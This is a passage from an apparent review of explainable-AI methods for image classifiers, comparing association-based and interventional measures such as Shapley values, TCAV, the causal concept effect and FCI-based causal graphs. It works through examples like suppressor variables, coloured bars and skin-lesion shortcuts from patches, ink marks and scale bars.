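The car correlates with the score but doesn't affect it. A feature can also affect the score without correlating with it. A suppressor, for example, carries no information about the class by itself but helps a network cancel noise in another feature. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, give the example of background pixels that show how bright the light is, which a network could use to correct the apparent brightness of an object.

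*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) restates a simple example from Haufe and colleagues (2014). One feature is the signal plus noise, x₁ = z + η, and the other is the noise alone, x₂ = η. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly.

Imagine a network that tells pale moths (z = 1) from dark ones (z = −1). Half of each kind sit in sunshine (η = 1) and half in shade (η = −1).

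| Moth | Light | Moth's brightness x₁ | Background brightness x₂ | Score x₁ − x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pale | Sun | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pale | Shade | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Dark | Sun | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dark | Shade | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A pale moth in shade looks exactly as bright as a dark moth in sunshine, but the background distinguishes them. The average score is 0 for both bright and dark backgrounds, so the background is uncorrelated with both the prediction and the label. If we repaint only the background, the average score over the four pictures is −1 when every background is bright and 1 when every background is dark. Changing the background from dark to bright therefore lowers the average score by 2, even though the observed difference is 0.

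Even observational Shapley values credit the background, because they average in its contribution when the moth's brightness is already known. For the pale moth in shade, they give 0.5 to each feature. Interventional values give 0 to the moth's brightness, which is exactly average, and 1 to the background. Wilming and colleagues prove that in a more general model with Gaussian noise, both versions, gradients and several other popular methods all credit the suppressor. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

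Whether this credit is an error depends on the question. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, and by that rule the background should get zero. Repainting the background changes the classifier's score, so the suppressor does have a causal influence on the decision, although they warn against concluding this. It would be wrong, however, to conclude that dark backgrounds are typical of pale moths. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that a feature with a high attribution score may only remove noise from another feature. A heat map that marks the background is therefore not enough to show that the network has learned a shortcut.

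Haufe and colleagues' remedy replaces each weight in a linear model with the covariance between that feature and the model's output, a measure of how far the two vary together. In the moth example, the covariance is 1 for the moth's brightness and 0 for the background, so the suppressor disappears. But the remedy removes suppressors by measuring correlation instead of each feature's effect on the output. In the bicycle example, it therefore gives 0.25 to the bicycle and 0.20 to the car, which the network does not use.

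Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on small pictures of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks against noisy backgrounds. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels similar, so background pixels carried information about the noise overlaid on the shape. This usually lowered the methods' scores. When the shapes could move and rotate, a simple edge detector that ignored the network beat nearly all of the methods on smoothed backgrounds. The scores measured how well each map matched the position of the shapes, so some of the "false positives" may be pixels that did affect the output. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen extended the covariance idea to single predictions of non-linear networks and reported fewer false positives on the same test.

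Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace suppression to a causal structure called a collider, an effect with two causes. Their example is a blood glucose reading G that depends on diabetes (Y = 1) and on the carbohydrates C in a patient's breakfast:

G = 85 + 0.4 C + 40 Y + noise.

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the reading is 145. If C was 60, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and the probability of diabetes is about 99%. If C was 100, the expected readings are 125 and 165, equally far from 145, so the probability stays at 15%. Among patients with the same reading, a larger breakfast therefore goes with a lower rate of diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrates as lowering the risk.

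Martin and Haufe's solution is to observe the feature under study but intervene on the features around it. Setting the glucose reading to 145 by hand gives no information about the patient, so breakfast no longer appears to matter and gets a value of zero. The zero describes breakfast's relation to diabetes, but a network trained on both features would still use breakfast to interpret the reading, so changing the breakfast input would change its output.

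A simpler way to avoid colliders is to consider each feature alone, but that misses features that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two features that are 0 or 1, but their example doesn't work because each feature alone predicts the product. It would work if the features were −1 or 1. Their own method requires knowing which features cause which, and Goyal and colleagues note that nobody has a good understanding of the complete causal graph for photographs.

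## Concepts that occur together: association and effect compared

Even without a complete causal graph for photographs, a researcher can measure whether a network responds to a concept by editing the concept into or out of pictures. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

where f is the network's output for a class, and C is 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. They compare it with the same difference without the interventions, which they call ConExp:

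ConExp = E[f | C = 1] − E[f | C = 0].

For the network that ignores cars, the car has a CaCE of 0 and a ConExp of 0.8.

ConExp requires only pictures with concept labels, but CaCE requires edited pictures, and CaCE's value depends on how they are edited. For example, pasting the same car into every street picture differs from the process that puts cars on real streets. The definition of CaCE also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. This assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as "indoors" and "outdoors".

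### How TCAV scores a concept

Goyal and colleagues also compare CaCE with TCAV, a popular method from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV works on activations, the numbers that a layer inside the network computes for a picture. To score the concept "striped" for the class "zebra", a researcher takes five steps:

1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures.
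2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

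Even a meaningless group of pictures produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The neutral TCAV score is thus 0.5, whereas the neutral value of CaCE is 0. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) confirms that random concepts often score very close to 0.5. TCAV also does not measure the size of the effect. A concept gets a TCAV score of 1.0 if it raises the zebra score in every picture, whether by a tiny amount or a lot. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), counting each picture as 0 or 1 can also make the TCAV score vary widely between runs.

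TCAV uses both correlation and intervention. Step 3 uses correlation to determine a direction in which to change the network's activations. Step 4 measures how the network responds to that change, which is a small intervention. Goyal and colleagues' description of TCAV as relying purely on correlations is therefore only partly right.

Suppose a layer contains two numbers, one for a bar's orientation (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical) and one for its colour (1 for red, −1 for green). The network's score for "horizontal" is three times the orientation number, so colour has no effect. If 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, the average orientation is 0.2 for red bars and −0.2 for green bars. A simple linear classifier might use the direction from the green average to the red average, which is (0.4, 2). Moving the activations in this direction raises the score at a rate of 3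 × 0.4 = 1.2 in every picture, so "red" gets a TCAV score of 1.0. A classifier that separated the groups by the colour number alone would use the direction (0, 2), and the rate would be zero.

Real concepts produce mixed directions like this. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds that "beard" and "necktie" have similar directions in networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because both often appear in pictures of men. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

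### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues tested the three measures on pictures of a single bar, with the bar's orientation as the class and its colour as the concept. They trained a small network on each of several datasets with different proportions of red bars, then repainted every test bar in the other colour to measure the true effect.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | ConExp | ConExp of a perfect classifier | TCAV |
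| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

In the first row, the network ignored colour, but both ConExp and TCAV gave colour some importance.

We calculated the column for a perfect classifier without using a network, assuming the two classes are equally common. A perfect classifier outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, so its average output for red bars is the share of red bars that are horizontal. In the last row, this share is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.50) = 0.66. For green bars it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.02, and the difference is 0.64. The reported ConExp values are all within 0.05 of the calculated differences, so they mostly reflect the dataset.

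At the other extreme, a network that used only colour would have a ConExp of 1.00 in every row. ConExp barely distinguishes the two extremes in the second row, where it would be 0.98 for an accurate network that ignored colour and 1.00 for one that used only colour. It is more useful in the first row, where 0.21 at least rules out a network that used only colour.

Across these four datasets, ConExp ranks the networks correctly by their reliance on colour, and TCAV does too, apart from one tie. But the ranking fails on another dataset, in which 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. With enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero. Its TCAV score was still 1.0, higher than the 0.96 of the network with a true effect of 0.47. A perfect classifier would have a ConExp of 0.80 on this dataset, more than the 0.69 of the network with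 a true effect of 0.39.

The researchers also coloured handwritten digits so that each digit tended to have its own colour. They measured the effect as the average change in the ten class probabilities. The largest possible value is 0.2, because switching completely from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. As the link between digit and colour weakened, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, while ConExp fell from 0.154 to 0.118. A deep network relied on colour more than a simple one trained on the same pictures, a difference that could not have been found from the class proportions alone.

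### Letting a generative model make the edits

Many concepts are much harder to change than the color of a bar. Measuring how "male" affects the class "doctor" would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate such edits with a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from this list, the class label and the concept label.

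Two methods estimate the concept's effect on the classifier's output. The decoder-only method draws a random list of numbers, decodes it once with the concept and once without, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two pictures. The encoder-decoder method starts with a real picture, encodes it, and decodes it with the concept label reversed. For example, a network trained on faces in which mostly women wore glasses gave one photograph a probability of 0.88 for "woman". The probability fell to 0.40 for a decoded version without glasses, an effect of 0.48.

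On the bars, the decoder-only estimates were within 0.05 of the true effects. The encoder-decoder estimates were often much too low, at 0.30 instead of 0.58 in the second row of the table and 0.04 instead of 0.39 in the last. This may be because the encoded numbers still contained the original colour, so the decoder did not fully change it.

The next experiment used scenes. The researchers pasted one object, always at the same size and place, into photographs of bathrooms and showers, and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the two apart. They chose these easily confused classes because networks trained on more distinct ones learned to ignore the object, so its effect was zero. The final experiment classified CelebA faces as male or female, with blonde hair as the concept.

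| Concept and classes | Share with the concept in each class | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | ConExp | TCAV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object, bathroom/shower | 60% / 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.230 | 0.723 |
| Object, bathroom/shower | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Object, bathroom/shower | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 | 0.490 | 0.944 |
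| Blonde hair, women/men | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair, women/men | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair, women/men | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 | 0.376 | 0.953 |

The decoder-only estimates were again much closer to the reference effect than ConExp was. For the scenes, the reference is the true effect, because the researchers could paste the object in or leave it out. The faces have no true value, so the reference comes from StarGAN, another generative network, which changed the hair colour in the test photographs. The encoder-decoder estimates match this reference almost exactly, but both methods compare a real photograph with a generated one. Since that comparison gave low values for the bars, the agreement might partly reflect a shared error.

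### Two checks on the generator

The generator is trained on the same pictures in which the concepts occur together, so it may add cars when asked for bicycles. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can rule this out and suggest two diagnostic tests instead.

One test uses the class label as the concept. Changing a 3 to a 7 should have a large effect on any good digit classifier, and a small estimate would suggest that the generator is weak. The other test uses a dummy concept assigned to pictures at random, whose effect should be zero. On the coloured digits, the estimates were 0.152 (out of a possible 0.2) and 0.003, so the generator passed both tests.

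An estimate can pass both tests and still be wrong, although failing either one suggests that it is badly wrong. The dummy concept is independent of everything else in the picture, so the generator does not have to separate it from any correlated feature. The dummy-concept test therefore gives little evidence about whether a generator can separate bicycles from cars.

### Later studies of concept effects

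Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, also used StarGAN to edit CelebA faces. One of their classifiers predicted whether people would call a face attractive. For faces that it had classified as unattractive, they estimated the probability that changing a concept would reverse the prediction. Adding arched eyebrows would reverse the prediction for an estimated 3.4% of the young women and 0.3% of the young men, although TCAV gave this concept scores of 0.995 and 0.977.

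These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because the TCAV score would be close to 1 if arched eyebrows raised every face's attractiveness score slightly, even if few scores crossed the threshold. But removing arched eyebrows reversed the prediction for 8.5% of women and 21.4% of men, more often than adding them did. This suggests that the TCAV score also has the wrong direction, provided that the edits changed nothing else. That is doubtful, because adding a "5 o'clock shadow" changed the prediction to attractive for 13.9% of the women's faces. The editing may have improved the faces in other ways.

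Bjøru and colleagues also allow an intervention on one concept to change others. In their causal model, make-up can make a nose look more pointed and eyebrows more arched. Adding make-up to young women's faces reversed 41.0% of the predictions when the nose and eyebrows changed with it, and 35.3% when only the make-up changed. The larger figure measures what would have happened if the women had worn make-up, while the smaller one is closer to the effect of a single concept, which Goyal and colleagues asked about.

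*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for classifiers that it can only query. One model names the concepts in a photograph, a second outlines each concept, and a third paints over the outlined area. The resulting drop in the predicted class's score is the concept's effect on that photograph, and *OCCAM* averages this effect over many photographs. Unlike CaCE's average, this one covers only photographs that originally contained the concept, because *OCCAM* only removes concepts.

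In one example, removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" lowers the class score much more than removing "beak" or "eye". The explanation a language model generated from this result is that the classifier relies mainly on high-level categories. But painting over the parrot also removes its beak and eyes, so the result doesn't show that the classifier uses a category instead of those parts.

### Inferring a causal graph from annotated pictures

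Sani and colleagues propose a method for cases where nobody can edit the pictures realistically or run the network on new ones. It needs only a set of annotated pictures and the network's prediction for each. It uses an existing algorithm called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) to infer a causal graph of the features and the prediction.

FCI starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent, either in all pictures or among pictures that share the same values of some other features. It then infers what it can about the directions of the remaining links from their pattern. Sani and colleagues add only the background knowledge that the prediction can't cause any feature of the picture. A link between a feature Z and the prediction can be one of three types.

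| Link | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Z → prediction | Z is a cause of the prediction. |
| Z ↔ prediction | Z is not a cause. An unmeasured common cause produces the association. |
| Z o→ prediction | Z is a cause, or there is an unmeasured common cause, or both. |

The unmeasured common cause may be another feature of the same picture that nobody annotated. Sani and colleagues simulate this case with four kinds of shape. Vertical bars and circles make a response more likely. Horizontal bars and circles make rectangles more likely, but rectangles don't affect the response. A hidden variable also makes horizontal bars common where vertical ones are rare. The researchers generated 5,000 pictures, trained a ResNet-18 to predict the response and then left the circle out of the list of features.

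FCI marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and linked the rectangle to the prediction with a two-headed arrow (↔). Both answers are right, as we can see by considering an ideal network. Under the simulation's formulas, such a network would predict a response whenever there is a vertical bar or a circle. It would be right 81% of the time, the same accuracy as the trained network.

Such a network predicts a response for 67% of pictures with a horizontal bar and 83% of those without one. The difference disappears among pictures that match on the vertical bar, so FCI removes the link between the horizontal bar and the prediction. (Sani and colleagues describe the horizontal bar as independent of the response from the start, but by their own formulas this is true only once the vertical bar is fixed.)

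Rectangles are associated with the prediction even among pictures without either bar, where the network predicts a response for 55% of those with a rectangle and 43% of those without. If rectangles caused the prediction, horizontal bars would still be associated with it after matching on the vertical bar, because horizontal bars tend to occur with rectangles. They are not associated with it after matching, so an unmeasured factor, which in this simulation is the circle, must affect both the rectangle and the prediction.

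### Why observation needs assumptions

This reasoning works only if the statistical pattern reflects the causal structure. Sani and colleagues make two main assumptions. The Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of everything it doesn't affect once its direct causes are fixed. Faithfulness means that independence never results from a coincidence, such as a feature raising the score through one route and lowering it by exactly as much through another. They also assume that the causal graph has no loops, that no annotated feature completely determines another, and that a simpler function of nameable features can approximate the network. Even then, the guarantees hold only as the number of pictures grows without limit.

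Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, show why some such assumptions are unavoidable. Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, about association, intervention and counterfactuals. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every causal model, answers to one kind of question do not determine all the answers to the next kind. From association to intervention there are no exceptions, since for every causal model there is another with the same observational probabilities but different results for some intervention.

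If any variables in the original model are correlated, Bareinboim and colleagues build a rival model in which a single hidden variable produces all the observed ones. This model fits the same data, but none of its observed variables affects any other.

The theorem concerns what follows from observations alone, so it doesn't rule out Sani and colleagues' method. Bareinboim and colleagues note that researchers can often recover parts of a causal graph if they add an assumption such as faithfulness. In the simulation, a rival causal model with one hidden variable would have to make the horizontal bar and the prediction independent by coincidence, which faithfulness forbids. With only one feature and a prediction correlated with it, there is no independence to use, so FCI can return nothing more specific than Z o→ prediction.

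### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues then applied the method to real photographs of birds. They used 3,538 pictures and grouped the species into nine classes, such as sparrows. A ResNet-18 reached 86.57% accuracy on the 529 test pictures. They condensed 312 yes-or-no annotations into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data. FCI most often identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. A heat map could not have separated wing shape from wing pattern, because both are in the same part of the picture.

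The second study used 239 chest X-rays, of which 120 showed pneumonia. Its seven features were findings, such as effusion, taken from radiologists' reports. Sani and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.55% with 50 X-rays reserved for testing, but no number of correct answers out of 50 gives that percentage, while 41 out of 55 does. With so few test X-rays, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Across 100 resamples, effusion, infiltration and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) were stable causes or possible causes of the prediction.

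Resampling measures how much the graph depends on which pictures are in the data, but does not test whether the assumptions hold. The samples are also small for this kind of test. Seven yes-or-no findings allow 128 combinations, which leaves fewer than two X-rays per combination on average. Even among the birds, four features with five values each would divide the pictures into 625 groups of about six. With groups this small, FCI may remove a link because there is too little data to detect an association. The absence of a stable link for a rare finding, such as a nodule, is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it.

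The choice of X-rays creates another problem, because the comparison images came from patients whose reports listed "no findings" and who presumably had none of the seven features. Any X-ray with effusion in this dataset must then be a pneumonia case. A network that recognised pneumonia by some other sign would still predict it more often for X-rays with effusion. FCI can allow for an unmeasured common cause, but the version Sani and colleagues used does not account for associations created by how researchers selected the data.

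Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no known correct graph to compare theirs with. They suggest checking their graphs in future with realistic edits, such as adding effusion to an X-ray. More recent work with FCI has similar limits. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses the algorithm because it allows for unmeasured causes, although it returns a set of possible graphs instead of one. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) merges the results from two ways of encoding the data to make the graph more stable, but doesn't test the method on simulated data with a known answer.

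### Comparing concepts jointly

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) also uses unaltered pictures, but it analyzes the network's activations and doesn't infer a causal graph. For each layer, it calculates how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the label. When two concepts could explain the same variation, the method attributes it to the one with the stronger association.

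The researchers tested ICON on VGG-16 networks that classify photographs of skin. One network was trained without any pictures containing a microscope lens. They tested it on sets of pictures in which the lens was increasingly common among melanomas, a type of skin cancer. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe, which checks whether a concept is readable from a layer, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. Other networks were trained with the lens in a growing share of melanoma pictures, up to 90%. For these, the importance ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about zero to 43%.

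This is good evidence that ICON is less prone to errors from correlations in the test pictures. However, Rane and colleagues assume that the first network's correct value is zero because it could not have learned to rely on the lens. An unfamiliar object can still change a network's output, and only comparing the same photographs with and without the lens would show whether it did. The rule for shared variation could also hide a shortcut that is almost perfectly correlated with the label.

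Rane and colleagues leave open when their results can be interpreted causally, and they recommend follow-up tests. They studied one network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON's results suggested that the network was mostly using the person's sex. When the researchers retrained it on people among whom sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, although the smaller training set may account for some of the drop.

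## Editing photographs to test a suspected cause

The causal concept effect averages over many pictures, so it doesn't show whether a concept mattered in any one of them. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2026) work on one photograph at a time. They change a chosen property in small steps and record the network's output at each step.

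### How a gradual edit works

To change the property, they mostly use an image-editing model, a network that redraws a photograph to match a written instruction. The editor starts from noise and removes it in stages. At each stage it predicts the noise both with and without the instruction, then combines the two predictions:

prediction used = prediction without + s × (prediction with − prediction without).

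A larger guidance scale, s, makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. A second scale, which the researchers held fixed, keeps the picture similar to the original. For one light-furred dog, the instruction was to change the fur colour to black. Raising s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15 gives 92 versions of the dog, from light to dark.

The classifier then scores every version. Penzel and Denzler estimate how fast its output changes at each version, ignore whether it rises or falls, and average the results. A result of 0.01 means the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step.

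The intermediate steps matter when an effect reverses. In one of the paper's examples, a young person's hair goes from brown to grey to white. A network might classify the grey-haired version as an older person but the white-haired version as a young person with dyed hair. Suppose that its "old" score over five versions is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The rates of change are 0.4, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and −0.4, and their average size is 0.32. Comparing only the first and last versions would give an effect of zero. With only two versions, the average size is the absolute difference between the two outputs, which is the single-picture counterpart of the causal concept effect, without its sign.

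Random fluctuations can also produce a high score. To check for this, the researchers shuffle the outputs into a random order 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. If the output follows the edit, the original score should differ clearly from the shuffled ones. It is usually lower, because a smooth change has smaller steps than the same values in random order. They call a result significant if such a score would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A tiny but steady effect can pass this test, so a significant result doesn't mean that the property matters much.

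### Fur colour in cats and dogs

Penzel and Denzler first tested the method on networks whose bias they had created. They sorted photographs of cats and dogs by fur colour, then trained one copy of a small network called ConvMixer on the full mixture, a second on only dark cats and light dogs, and a third on only light cats and dark dogs.

The two biased networks reached 93.9% and 92.8% accuracy on test pictures with the same pairing of colour and animal, but only 45.8% and 48.5% when the pairing was reversed. A network that used colour alone would have got almost every reversed picture wrong, so these networks also used other features.

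The researchers then darkened the fur of the light-furred dog and separately darkened the background. They also lightened the fur of all the dark-furred cats in the test set.

| Network | Fur score, one dog | Did the prediction change? | Background score, same dog | Fur score, average for dark-furred cats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | 0.0015 |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
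| Trained on light cats and dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | 0.0031 |

Recolouring the dog's fur changed both biased networks' predictions, while the unbiased network predicted "dog" throughout. Darkening the background did not change any network's prediction.

The fur scores for the single dog barely differ between the networks. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over 92 versions scores about 0.011, which matches the scores of both biased networks. The unbiased network's cat output stayed below 0.5, so a steady climb would score at most about 0.0055. Its actual score of 0.0099 therefore suggests that the output rose and fell repeatedly, assuming that Penzel and Denzler scored the same 0-to-1 outputs that they plotted. Such fluctuations raise the score in the same way as a switch from one class to the other, so for one photograph the plot of the outputs is more informative than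 the score.

The averages over many pictures separate the networks much better, probably because fluctuations at different steps cancel out. Penzel and Denzler's supplementary material gives results for the other three combinations of animal and colour. Across all four, the unbiased network scored between 0.0009 and 0.0015 and the biased ones between 0.0025 and 0.0047. On ten dark-furred cats whose edits the researchers had checked by eye, the unbiased network scored 0.0064 and the biased ones 0.0121 and 0.0108. These scores are all higher, presumably because failed edits had lowered the other averages.

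The background results in the supplement are more mixed. Editing the background did not change any network's average prediction over ten dogs or over ten cats. But strong edits changed some individual predictions, and the unbiased network classified some of the darkened dog photographs as cats. Penzel and Denzler suspect that their edit also darkened the animals.

They compared these edits with a correlational test, which checks whether a property and the prediction remain associated among pictures with the same label. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) had used this kind of test in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, on networks that judge from drone images whether cauliflowers are ready to harvest. After accounting for the label, they still found an association between one network's predictions and the recording date.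 They warned that such a result doesn't show how the predictions would respond if a feature changed.

For the cats and dogs, the majority of three statistical tests indicated that all three networks used fur colour but only the biased ones used the background. But the network trained on dark cats, which the tests had flagged for using the background, responded least to background edits in both groups of ten pictures, with scores of 0.00015 and 0.00004. The unbiased network, which the tests had not flagged, scored 0.0029 and 0.0008. One possible reason is that bright lighting makes both the background and the fur look lighter, so a network that responds to fur also appears to respond to the background. The tests also gave conflicting results, with one flagging both properties for every network and another flagging neither for any.

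A property's effect can also vary during training. Penzel and Denzler trained eight network architectures to tell young faces from old ones, and after every round of training they tested the networks on a photograph of a young person edited to have grey hair. With a DenseNet121 pretrained on ImageNet, the edit changed the prediction at 86 of 101 checks. With the same architecture trained from scratch, it changed the prediction at only 5, although the two networks ended with similar accuracies (85.8% and 84.2%). Even the first network relied on hair colour after some rounds and not others, so an explanation of its prediction for this face might not hold for a copy saved one round later.

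### Coloured patches on skin photographs

The same method can test for a shortcut in medical pictures. The ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs, includes pictures of benign moles from a study of children, with large coloured patches next to the mole. Correlational studies had already found that networks trained on such pictures predict differently when a patch is present. Penzel and Denzler tested whether the patch itself changes the prediction.

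They trained four network designs to tell benign moles from melanoma. The biased version of each was trained on data in which half of the benign pictures contained patches, and the unbiased version was trained on pictures without patches. They then took ten melanoma pictures that the networks classified correctly and gradually faded in five different patches, from transparent to solid.

| Network | Score, trained without patches | Score, trained with patches |
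| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

On average, the patch led the biased ResNet18, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt to classify melanoma as a healthy mole. The biased ViT also moved towards "healthy", but its average prediction stayed at melanoma. A patch next to a melanoma doesn't make it benign, so the patch causes the prediction without causing the label.

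This is stronger evidence than the fur experiment because the researchers cut out real patches and pasted them in instead of relying on an editing model, so they knew exactly what had changed. The unbiased networks also served as a control. If the pasting itself had disrupted the classifiers' predictions, the unbiased networks' predictions would probably have changed too, but they hardly did.

### Pen marks and scale bars

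Surgeons often mark the skin around a suspicious spot with a dye called gentian violet. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler and colleagues, 2019) tested how these marks affect a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the marks raised the network's melanoma scores and caused more false alarms over benign moles.

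An ink mark on the skin has no effect on the correct diagnosis, but it may still be a useful clue in training pictures. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions the risk that doctors outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. The lesion's appearance would then be a common cause of the ink and of a melanoma diagnosis, and a network could learn to treat ink as a sign of cancer.

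In the training pictures, patches were correlated with benign moles, so adding one can make the network miss a melanoma. Ink was correlated with melanomas, so adding it can make the network classify a benign mole as malignant. Missing a melanoma is worse for the patient, though a false alarm can lead to unnecessary surgery.

Winkler, Sies, Fink and their co-authors tested another suspected cause, the scale bar that many skin cameras add to a picture. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), they superimposed different scale bars on pictures and ran them through a classifier already on the market. The bars did not significantly change its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it caught, which stayed between 87% and 95.7%. But four of the bars sharply reduced its specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly cleared, to between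 0% and 43.9%.

Only two of the bars significantly reduced the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. The area fell from 0.953 to as low as 0.520, where 0.5 is guessing. The other two harmful bars may mainly have raised all the scores, so that benign lesions crossed the threshold but still ranked below most melanomas. A different threshold could correct those errors, but not the worse ranking caused by the first two bars.

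Winkler and colleagues advise leaving scale bars out of pictures meant for such a network unless the network has specific safeguards. Another option is to retrain the network. *Skin Deep Unlearning* reports that methods for removing bias notably reduced the effects of markings and other artefacts, although the best method depended on the artefact.

### Whether the comparison with heat maps is fair

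Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, at predicting whether an edit changes the network's output. In practice this must mean a change in the predicted class, since almost any edit changes the output slightly. For each heat-map method, they made one map before the edit and one after it, and computed the mean squared difference between them. They treated a large difference as a prediction that the output would change.

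| Networks | Accuracy of the gradual-edit score | Accuracy of the six heat-map methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cats and dogs, unbiased | 86.1% | 84.7–84.8% |
| Cats and dogs, trained on dark cats | 84.3% | 58.6–67.7% |
| Cats and dogs, trained on dark dogs | 82.2% | 56.5–67.1% |
| Skin lesions, four designs | 92.9–95.5% | 72.8–80.3% |

The comparison favours the gradual-edit score because Penzel and Denzler compute that score from the network's outputs on the edited pictures, and those outputs already show whether the prediction changed. Anyone could answer correctly every time by comparing the first and last outputs. The task therefore doesn't test whether the score can predict anything the researchers haven't already measured.

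The test also used heat maps for a purpose they weren't designed for. A map can change a lot while the prediction stays the same, because darkening the fur alters the numbers used to compute the map at every pixel of the animal. Squaring and averaging the differences also discards their positions and signs, which a heat map is meant to show.

The choice of threshold also makes the figures harder to interpret. Each method used the threshold that maximised its accuracy, so a method with no useful information could still score well by always giving the more common answer. On the unbiased network, six quite different heat-map methods scored within 0.2 points of one another, probably because they were all just predicting "no change". The gradual-edit score did only slightly better.

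The results support the narrower conclusion that a change in a heat map is a poor guide to whether recolouring an animal will change the prediction. Penzel and Denzler present the score as a complement to heat maps rather than a replacement. Editing the dog's colour, ears and head shape separately might distinguish properties that a heat map marks in the same place.

### Searching for the property automatically

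All of these studies began with a suspect. Other researchers have built programs that search for properties whose change moves the output.

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train a generator that makes pictures from a short list of numbers, divided into two groups. Training rewards the generator for producing realistic pictures and for making the classifier's output depend strongly on the first group. The second group is meant to describe everything else.

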